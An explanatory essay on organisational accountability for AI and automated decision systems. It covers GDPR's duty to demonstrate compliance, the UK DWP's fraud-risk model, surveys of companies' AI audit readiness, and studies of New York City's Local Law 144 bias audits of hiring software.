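# Accountability for AI systems and the evidence organisations can produce for it

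## What accountability for an automated system requires

An organisation is accountable for an automated system when it answers for what the system does and can show that it has met its duties. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) governs how organisations handle personal data and applies to most systems that make decisions about people. Article 5(2) requires the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the data, to "be responsible for" compliance with a list of principles, including fairness and accuracy, and to "be able to demonstrate" that compliance. The UK kept the rule when it left the EU, and the *Guide to accountability and governance* from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, treats responsibility for compliance and the ability to demonstrate it as separate elements.

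A controller is responsible whether or not it says so, and organisations that build or use AI rarely deny their responsibility. Producing evidence that they have met it takes work, because somebody has to write things down at the time, keep the records, and hand them over in a form that the person asking can use. The subject here is the gap between accepting responsibility and being able to produce that evidence.

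In its *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (2010), the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, complained that organisations often failed to turn legal principles into internal practice. It proposed a clause requiring controllers to take appropriate and effective measures and to prove that they had done so when a regulator asked. Under the proposal, the regulator would have an immediate ground for action against a controller that failed to supply this evidence, even if nobody had shown that the controller had broken any other rule.

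In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a claim against Bulgaria's tax agency, after hackers had obtained and disclosed personal data it held. The court held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. It reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if the people whose data had leaked had to prove the measures were inadequate.

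### An actor, a forum and consequences

Researchers who study accountability for algorithms mostly start from a model by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences such as fines, a forced resignation or bad publicity, which the forum need not impose itself. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

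The forum can be a parliament, a court, a regulator or auditor, a professional body, or the public and the groups that speak for it. An organisation usually faces several of these at once, and they want different things from it.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, uses a machine learning model to assess fraud risk in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The model sorts requests into high risk and not high risk, and staff look into the ones it refers. DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to the fairness assessment in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A wrongly flagged claimant may wait longer for money they need now.

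If no actor can be held responsible for a decision, the claimant has nobody to ask about it. This can happen when an office buys its scores from a supplier, because the office can point to the supplier's design and the supplier can point to the office's decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party had supplied the system and intellectual property rights protected its workings.

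Suppose the office acknowledges the score and publishes its error rates online every year, but no particular body is responsible for reading them. The office is being transparent, but Bovens insists that transparency alone is not accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular.

A forum may also be free to ask questions and still not get an answer. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the DWP how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what share the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (age, disability, race and so on). The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply also covered staffing, savings targets and the overall rate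 of benefit fraud, but gave none of the figures Spencer had requested. The word "directly" may make the reply accurate, because the model's referrals go to a member of staff first. But the reply did not show how many people the model had picked out or who they were. The department had published some statistics of this kind for 2024–25 in its *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances machine learning model*, which the reply did not mention.

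Judgement can fail too. If the office gives a parliamentary committee the model's full technical specification but no member can understand it, the committee cannot use it to hold the office to account.

Finally, a forum can question an organisation, understand its answers and condemn its conduct without any consequences following. As Bovens notes, many national auditors and ombudsmen are in roughly this position by design. They expose mismanagement and recommend changes, but then depend on parliament to press the minister. A German asylum case shows how limited the consequences can be even in court. The migration office had rejected an application on the basis of an electronic file. The court asked for the complete record of processing activities that the regulation requires for such a file, but the office did not produce one. In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte electronique judiciaire)*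 (2023), the Court of Justice held that the lack of a record did not by itself make the processing unlawful, so the applicant had no right on that ground to have the data erased. The German court had also pointed out that national law forbids data protection fines against public authorities. A regulator could still have issued a reprimand or an order, though either would have been much less than the applicant wanted.

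### Records about a system and records from it

The forum mostly needs records from the actor. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides these records into two kinds. Records about a system describe how people commissioned, built, tested and approved it, and include contracts, risk assessments, training data, test reports and staff manuals. Records from a system describe what happened when it ran, such as the inputs it received, the scores it gave and the actions that staff took on screen.

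The benefits office needs both records about the system and logs of individual decisions. Its logs might show that staff looked into every request scoring above 0.7, but a record about the system is needed to show whether anyone had a reason for choosing 0.7, or tested how 0.6 or 0.8 would have affected disabled claimants. The design document may require a caseworker to reconsider each flagged request with an open mind. Only the logs can show that caseworkers agreed with the score 99 times in 100 and spent forty seconds on each request.

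Software can log a score and a time automatically, but if a caseworker overrides the score because the claimant has just left hospital, the reason survives only if somebody writes it down. Cobbe and colleagues call one common result "unwitting opacity", where the people responsible never think to record an organisational decision, perhaps because they do not see that anyone will need it. Such gaps can also mislead an investigation. If an office has detailed logs from its model but no record of how managers set the rules around it, an investigator who finds unfair delays will tend to blame the model, because that is what the records cover.

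Accountability requires an organisation to keep useful records rather than all records. A regulator who receives ten million log lines may learn less than one who receives four pages, and an organisation can overwhelm a regulator this way deliberately or by accident. Storing everything also means storing a great deal of information about claimants and staff. Cobbe and colleagues list four qualities that make a record useful, each of which depends on the forum receiving it.

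The record has to be relevant to the account the organisation owes. A claimant wants to know why her payment is late, while an auditor wants to see the pattern across all claimants. The record also has to be accurate, which means correct, complete and representative. Representativeness is easy to miss. If the office investigates only the requests its model flags, its files can show how many flagged people had committed fraud but not how many unflagged people had, so nobody can tell whether the model finds fraud better than random selection would. The DWP's public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes sending staff a mix of high-risk requests and a control group. The stated purpose is to reduce human bias, but the control group also gives an auditor a comparison if the office keeps the outcomes for both groups.

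A useful record is also proportionate, with as much detail as the question needs, whether that is yearly totals or the individual file. And it is comprehensible to its readers. A table of model coefficients might satisfy a statistician at the regulator but be useless to a benefits tribunal.

### Five steps of evidence

Organisations offer very different things as evidence that they run a system responsibly. It helps to sort them into five steps, each shown here with an example of what the benefits office might produce.

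1. A stated principle: "We use data fairly."
2. A written policy: every year, staff must test the score for unequal effects on different groups, and a named director must approve the result.
3. A record that staff followed the policy: this year's test, with its date, data, findings and the director's signature.
4. A record that an outsider has checked: an auditor has obtained the underlying data and confirmed that the test took place and came out as the office reported.
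5. A measured result: how many people the score wrongly flagged, how long they waited, and how this differed between groups.

It is tempting to read each step as a sign that the next is probably in place. None of them implies it.

A principle states a value but does not specify who must do what by when. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research, has a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that act on other systems with some autonomy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability in that report as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and add that the practices and evidence behind the ten vary considerably in maturity. Two developers could endorse auditability even though one keeps usable logs and the other has not decided what to log.

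A policy sets out who must do what, but it is written beforehand, so it cannot show that anyone did it. The ICO therefore expects organisations to show that they have implemented and followed their policies as well as drafted them. The Court of Justice took the same view in the Bulgarian case, holding that a national court must examine how the controller applied its measures and what effect they had in practice, not only how it intended to meet its obligations.

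A record that staff followed the policy is much better evidence, but the organisation wrote it and chose which groups to compare, which months of data to use and what size of gap to call acceptable. For example, Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal DWP analysis of the advances model, released through a freedom of information request, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department nevertheless saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". That conclusion may be defensible, because a disparity can have an innocent explanation and staff reviewed the cases the model referred. But the department ran the model, measured the disparities and decided they were tolerable, and a reader of the 11 released pages could not test that decision.

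An outsider's check removes part of this problem, but only for the question the outsider asked. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reported on its own enquiries into the same model. After visiting the department and seeing classified information, the IMA (2026) was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model, though it could not publish the details. This check is stronger evidence than another statement from the department, but it mainly covers what goes into the model. Outcomes can still differ by nationality if a permitted input varies with it, so the IMA's assurance is compatible with the earlier finding of a disparity. The department also assured the IMA that it had acted to identify and reduce inequalities, but how well that worked would have to be measured.

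The Working Party said in 2010 that a controller can put measures in place, verify them and still break the law, so good procedures should not create a presumption of compliance. Only a measured result shows what happened to claimants, and it covers only what was measured. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the NAO, the UK's national auditor, reports that the advances model has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, but this figure does not measure how many honest people waited longer for an advance.

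The earlier steps also remain necessary once the result is known. When the Bulgarian agency's data leaked, the Court of Justice refused to infer from the leak alone that the agency's security had been inadequate. Finding out whether an organisation was careless or unlucky requires checking the records of what it did.

### What it means when the evidence is missing

When an outsider asks for evidence and does not get what it needs, there are three possible findings, and people often run them together.

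An organisation may have no record to produce. For example, it may never have tested a fraud score on disabled claimants, or it may have done so and kept no note of the test. A power to demand documents does not help in these cases. Reconstructing the decision afterwards is a poor substitute, because the people who made it may have left or may remember it too favourably.

An organisation may hold a record without disclosing it. In its transparency record, the DWP withholds the name and version of the advances model under the law enforcement exemption in freedom of information law. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the department also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. There can be good reasons for withholding, since a fraudster who knows what the model looks for can avoid it. A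 forum with the right access can still use a secret record, as the IMA's visit showed. Outsiders lack that access, and more record-keeping would not provide it.

An organisation may disclose a record that proves little. This outcome is the easiest to mistake for success because the organisation did produce a document. For example, a signed form can confirm that a fairness test took place without giving the result, and an average error rate can be low even when the rate for one small group is high.

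Outsiders often cannot tell whether a record is missing or has been withheld. According to the judgment, the German migration office "did not produce a complete record", which could mean that the record never existed, existed only in part, or was withheld. Studies based on public documents have the same limit. If researchers find no risk assessment on a company's website, they have shown only that the company did not publish one there. Someone with the power to inspect the company's internal records would have to determine whether it ever carried one out.

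## What organisations say about their own readiness for an audit

Researchers who cannot inspect an organisation's records can ask its staff what it keeps, as Chappidi and colleagues did in a survey of 100 practitioners. They recruited 400 people with experience in software development through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and screened them with a short questionnaire. They invited those who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems to take the full survey, stopping at 100. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less. They included developers, consultants and data analysts, who are likely to know a system's logs well but may never have dealt with a regulator.

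Most respondents said their organisations keep records of some kind. In 87% of cases, the organisation automatically recorded information about its system, such as customer details, usage logs and performance measures. In 47%, people also kept records by hand, most often notes on how the system was designed and updated. Only one of the respondents who explained why they kept records by hand mentioned regulation.

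Organisations' reasons for keeping records in general were mostly internal too. Respondents could choose several reasons, and 74% said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, 65% to verify that the system worked correctly or to find faults, and only 31% for legal or regulatory compliance. Chappidi and colleagues expect organisations to add new legal requirements on top of these existing records. At least 19% of respondents' organisations had already added record-keeping to a system that was in use.

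Only 16% of respondents said their organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details or entries that nobody could reconcile. This is weak evidence that the other records were sound, because people rarely find faults without looking for them, and only 11% had received an outside query or challenge. Only 15% thought their organisation was failing to record something it should, which Chappidi and colleagues read as relatively high satisfaction. But people who use records mainly for debugging may be satisfied with records that a regulator would find useless. The sample is also small, so even if it had been drawn at random from practitioners, the true figure behind the 16% could be anywhere from about 10% to 24%.

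### How record-keeping changes the work

Chappidi and colleagues use the survey to support an idea they call "accountability capture". When an organisation changes its work to produce records for accountability, the changes can have unintended effects. They adapted the term from Philip Agre, who wrote in the 1990s about companies reorganising work so that computers could track it. Agre divided the process into five stages, which the benefits office from the previous section can illustrate.

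Suppose the office wants a record of how caseworkers use the fraud score. It first breaks their work into units, such as opening a file, reading the score and overriding it (analysis). It then decides how the units fit together, such as by requiring a reason code for every override (articulation), and tells staff to work that way (imposition). Next it changes the software so that a caseworker cannot override a score without choosing a code (instrumentation). Finally, managers and auditors store and study the results, and may revise the codes (elaboration). A caseworker whose claimant has just left hospital may then find no code that fits. She can pick the nearest one, which makes the record wrong, or accept the score because it takes fewer clicks, which means the record-keeping has changed the decision.

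In the survey, 58% of the 100 respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of those thought the changes were positive. Some said that colleagues had become more careful or had started to take documentation seriously. But 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. A few described colleagues who became less active or depressed, and one spoke of an "Orwellian feeling". Employees had some reason to worry, since 47% of respondents said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

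One respondent described people changing data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens. But an auditor there would have received complete records on request and still have been misled. To catch the change, the auditor would have needed an edit history that those employees could not alter.

### Three business surveys from 2026

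Several organisations have asked businesses more directly whether they could account for their AI. For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior leaders and found that 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. A few months later, Schellman, a firm that audits and certifies companies' compliance, published *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026). In that survey, 74% of the 525 respondents believed they could already pass an AI compliance audit, although only 27% described their governance programme as fully mature.

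*Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports a larger poll by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors and related occupations. ISACA asked about explaining an AI incident rather than passing an audit, and explaining an incident is closer to what Bovens means by giving an account to a forum.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Thornton | 950 senior leaders at US companies, February–March 2026 | Whether they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days | 22% very confident |
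| Schellman | 525 US professionals involved with AI, April–May 2026 | Whether they could pass an AI compliance audit today | 74% believed they could |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, early 2026 | Whether their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators | 43% completely or fairly confident |

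About three-quarters of Grant Thornton's sample doubted they would pass an audit, while about three-quarters of Schellman's expected to pass. These results seem contradictory. Neither firm publishes its questionnaire alongside its headline findings, but the details they do give explain much of the difference.

Much of the difference between the Grant Thornton and Schellman results probably comes from the threshold each firm used. Grant Thornton's 78% includes everyone who was less than very confident, and most of these people did not expect to fail. Among the 100 energy leaders in the sample, 17% felt ready for an audit and 9% had little or no confidence in their controls, according to Grant Thornton's *Energy insights* (2026). The other 74% said that controls existed but that the evidence for them was fragmented across teams, systems and vendors. Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026)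 shows a similar spread among 50 bankers, with 18% fully confident, 20% not confident and the majority in between. Many of those in the middle might well have said yes if Schellman had asked them whether they could pass an audit.

Even within a single ISACA poll, the share of respondents counted as confident depends heavily on the cut-off. ISACA (2026) includes people who were only "fairly" confident in its 43%, though its press release describes the same group as having high confidence. In a separate release on 681 European respondents (ISACA, 2026), 42% were confident they could explain an incident, but only 11% were completely confident.

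The respondents were also imagining different audits. According to Grant Thornton's *Insurance insights* (2026), the most confident answer meant passing an independent review "with centralized evidence" in the next 90 days. A leader who thought the company had excellent controls but scattered paperwork would have had to choose a weaker answer. Schellman's published description mentions no such condition. Neither firm's summary names the standard the auditor would apply, so respondents had to decide for themselves what passing would involve.

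Finally, the two firms surveyed different people. Only 234 of Grant Thornton's respondents worked in IT, while 390 worked in operations and 313 in finance. Schellman surveyed people involved in evaluating, deploying, securing or governing AI, all at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue. People who run technology tend to be more optimistic about it. Grant Thornton's *Without C-suite alignment, AI performance sputters* (2026) reports that 47% of chief information and technology officers were very confident of passing the audit, compared with 30% of chief financial officers and 22% of the whole sample. Nobody has asked the same people both firms' questions, so it is not known how much of the gap each difference explains.

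Schellman's figures give reason to doubt its respondents' confidence. Only 57% said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, so even if all of them expected to pass an audit, another 17% of respondents expected to pass without a policy. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% expected to pass without procedures for responding to AI incidents. Some audits might not require either document, but an organisation without them would have trouble showing who was supposed to do what.

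Schellman's headline continues "Only 27% Actually Are", which this evidence does not support. The 27% is the share of respondents who called their own programmes fully mature, so it is a self-report like the 74%. An organisation can also pass an audit without a fully mature programme.

All three organisations have something to sell to readers who feel unprepared. Grant Thornton offers AI governance consulting, and says in its energy report that it designed the research to identify barriers to getting value from AI, which it helps clients overcome. Schellman sells AI audits and certification, while ISACA sells training and credentials in AI auditing. These commercial interests may have influenced which figures the organisations chose to emphasise, though they don't mean that any of the figures are false. Grant Thornton's and Schellman's results both suggest that companies need help. Grant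 Thornton used a strict test of confidence and found most companies unready, while Schellman used a looser one and contrasted it with a strict test of maturity.

The surveys measure what people believe about their organisations' evidence, and nobody checked the evidence itself. Grant Thornton's *A widening ‘AI proof gap’ is emerging* (2026), the press release for its survey, acknowledges that the answers are self-reported perceptions and that it uses the word "audit" only conceptually. The surveys therefore cannot show what proportion of companies would pass an audit, or whether a company that failed would do so because it had no records, would not hand them over, or had records that proved little. They do suggest that many senior people doubt they could assemble good evidence quickly. Such doubts deserve some weight, because executives have little obvious reason to understate how well they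 run their companies. In energy and insurance, most respondents said that the controls existed and that the problem was scattered evidence, though they could be wrong about the controls too.

Surveys can measure what people don't know more easily than they can measure readiness. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether it had a documented process for shutting down or overriding one. Some of those organisations may well have such a process, but the respondents work in fields such as audit, security and governance, and the process is of limited use in an emergency if people in these jobs don't know it exists.

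### Pilots and fully integrated AI

The largest difference in Grant Thornton's survey is between companies at different stages of using AI. Of those still piloting it, 7% were very confident of passing the audit, compared with 74% of those that had fully integrated it. None of the 28 respondents at the earliest stage, exploration, were very confident.

Grant Thornton concludes that companies build up their governance as they adopt AI, and that good governance helps them adopt it faster. This is plausible, because a company that uses AI across its operations has probably had to decide who approves new systems, what to log and what to do when something breaks, while a company with two pilots may not have started making these decisions. If Grant Thornton is right, some of the missing evidence should appear as companies gain experience.

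Confidence may also grow faster than the evidence behind it. The same person rated both the company's progress with AI and its chances in an audit, so an optimistic respondent would tend to rate both highly. Optimism varies widely even within one department, with 75% of chief information officers very confident in their ability to implement AI across the company, compared with 36% of technology staff. A company that has fully integrated AI also has more systems to document, which should make an audit harder to pass if its record-keeping has not kept up.

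The survey cannot settle this because it ran only once, for less than four weeks. Grant Thornton describes the companies as "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey", but it did not follow any of them from one stage to the next. It also claims in its recommendations that fully integrated companies are "10 times more likely to pass" an audit. That claim is based on the difference in companies' confidence, as none of them took an audit for the survey.

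Nine of the 50 bankers were fully confident, but only one said AI was fully integrated into operations, so at least eight of the nine must have had grounds for confidence other than full integration. An auditor could check how good such grounds are by asking companies at both stages for the same documents and giving them 90 days to produce them.

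## New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to publish audits of software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote. Researchers can therefore look for the published audits instead of relying on surveys. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as a first in the United States. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, consulted on two drafts of the detailed rules before finalising them in April 2023.

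### What an employer has to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to any "automated employment decision tool". Such a tool must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simplified output about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview. A program that only transcribes video interviews does not count. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion. Screening includes the early stages, so the law can cover software that sorts CVs even if a manager makes the final choice.

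Under DCWP's rules, software substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer can easily fall outside this definition. *New Research*, by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language but treats a couple of other factors as equally important. The law does not apply to that company. If its hiring managers in practice pay most attention to the AI's output, it is hard to see how anyone outside the company would find out.

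Each employer uses these tests to decide whether the law covers it, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. Two employers using identical software can correctly reach different answers if they give it different weight.

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, of each race or ethnicity, and of each combination of the two, such as Black women. The auditor then compares each group with the group that the tool selects most often:

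impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median.

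US federal agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. The women's ratio of 0.84 is above that threshold, but discrimination is still possible. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the method is relevant to the job.

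Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.65 for Asian applicants. The employer could keep using that tool under this law. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, DCWP's guidance confirms that employers do not have to act on an audit's outcome, although other discrimination laws still apply to them.

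Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website. The summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool.

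The employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and of the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It can put this notice on its website or in the job advert, or send it by post or email. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process if one is available, but this law does not require the employer to offer one.

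An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day it uses a tool unlawfully counts as a separate violation.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The researchers had picked 391 employers at random from a list that included recent employers of Cornell graduates and leading internship providers, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

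The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one, so these figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", a term that does not indicate whether a particular employer has complied. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, which have different consequences under the city's rules.

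| Possible explanation | Does an audit exist? | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not use a covered tool | No | No |
| It uses a covered tool but does not know about the law | Probably not | Yes |
| It uses hiring software but has decided that the law does not cover it | Probably not | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Not yet | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
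| It has had an audit but keeps the results private | Yes | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It has had an audit and sends notices by email or post | Yes | No, because the rules allow such notices |
| It has posted the audit or notice somewhere hard to find | Yes | Possibly, because the rules require a conspicuous place |

The employers' replies give some idea of which explanations are common. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the researchers had missed. The last said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs based in New York. The 23 may all have been right, but the researchers had no way to check. Most employers did not reply, and one that was breaking the law would have had little reason to reply.

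Some employers seem to have audits they have not published. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took its report down before their study began. A saved copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not respond when the researchers asked about it, and may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

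An employer with a poor bias audit result has a reason to withhold it, because someone suing for discrimination could use it as evidence. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination case could cost much more.

If employers withhold poor results, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports they collected, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Selective publication would explain the difference, though Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove this from their data. The auditors may also have been generalising from an unusual set of clients.

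### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and job position as one audit. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, which often includes some automated processing. The gap does not show how many companies broke the law, because much of the software may fall outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

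The city had no public collection of audits, so the search took hundreds of hours over about 18 months. The team looked through careers pages, individual job adverts and privacy policies, ran keyword searches in search engines, and compared their list with other researchers' lists. When they found an audit on an auditor's website, they searched the same site for more.

Some of the audits disappeared during the search. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which overwrote the old one. The law requires a summary of only the most recent audit, so employers have no clear duty to keep earlier ones online. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but they still had to drop one report that disappeared before they had saved it properly. Without the older versions, outsiders cannot tell whether a tool's results have improved or worsened.

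Of the 25 reports the researchers found from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. Some of the other employers may have missed the yearly deadline, and some may have stopped using the tool. For 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. For 62%, they could not identify the job.

The quality of the data also varied. The rules normally require historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants, and 75% of the reports used it. An auditor can use test data if there is not enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9%. One auditor used a random number function to generate scores for fake applicants. In another case, the test data produced the same selection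 rate for every group. Audits like these provide little or no information about how the tool assesses real applicants.

Historical data can also mislead, because the rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the pool came from the employer that posted the audit on its website. For example, one company might interview everyone who scores above 50, while another interviews only people who score above 90. The tool might advance men and women equally at the first company but mostly men at the second, and the pooled figures could hide the difference. Using the median score causes a similar problem for scoring tools, since few employers will have set their cut-off exactly at the median.

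Pooling may also explain why some employers' audits contained identical figures. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted audits of tools sold by HireVue, a hiring software company, and the researchers thought these probably included results from the same analyses. It was unclear from the audits when or why this had happened.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. One of the city's worked examples contains 23 ratios, and a single low one would put an audit among the 53%. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each tool's breakdowns by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8.

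None of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group, while the other sets showed no such clear pattern. Some low ratios are probably due to chance, because many of the groups are small. In the city's "culture fit" example, only 12 applicants are Asian women, and three of them scored above the median. Two more would have raised their scoring rate from 25% to 42%.

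Employers are evidently willing to publish some unfavourable results, so they do not seem to hide every audit with a low ratio. They may still hide the worst ones.

Auditors interpreted even the impact ratio in different ways. Under the city's definition, it cannot be higher than 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed on which groups could be the benchmark.

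### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits reported that some of this information was missing. In several audits, far more applicants had missing information than known information.

In the earlier example, the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gave women an impact ratio of 0.84. Suppose it also assessed 50 people whose sex was not recorded, and advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 52 of 150 women, or about 35%, and their ratio falls to about 0.69. If all 50 were men, it advanced 60 of 150 men, or 40%, so men had the lower selection rate, with a ratio of about 0.95. The published 0.84 could therefore come from a tool that fails the four-fifths rule for women or from one that slightly favours them.

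A reader of a real audit would usually know even less. The rules require the employer to publish the number of people in the unknown category, but not how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated the widest possible range. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded category, then:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate of the group ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

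The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. Dividing each limit by the published rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. For the women in the example, that range is 0.56 to about 1.23.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. The lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. This is a worst case, and they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share below 0.8 fell to 28%. They doubted that assumption too, because earlier research suggests that people who withhold these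 details often differ from people who give them.

The problem is worst for small groups. One of the city's worked examples includes 41 Native American applicants, of whom the tool selected 18, for an impact ratio of 0.85. The calculations exclude 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Native American, the true ratio could be from about 0.12 to 1.78. The auditor could also have left this ratio out, because the rules allow that for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

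Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards, even though the audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

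### Repairs and enforcement

Researchers could find these faults only because the law made employers publish figures that had been private. Gerchick and colleagues have combined the results into an open dataset, which lets others compare tools, auditors and years. The law has also created work for independent auditors. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that employers have to stop, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. The employer that kept such tools out of its New York hiring may have done this. No one knows whether its applicants are better off, because employers do not have to publish comparable figures for human reviewers.

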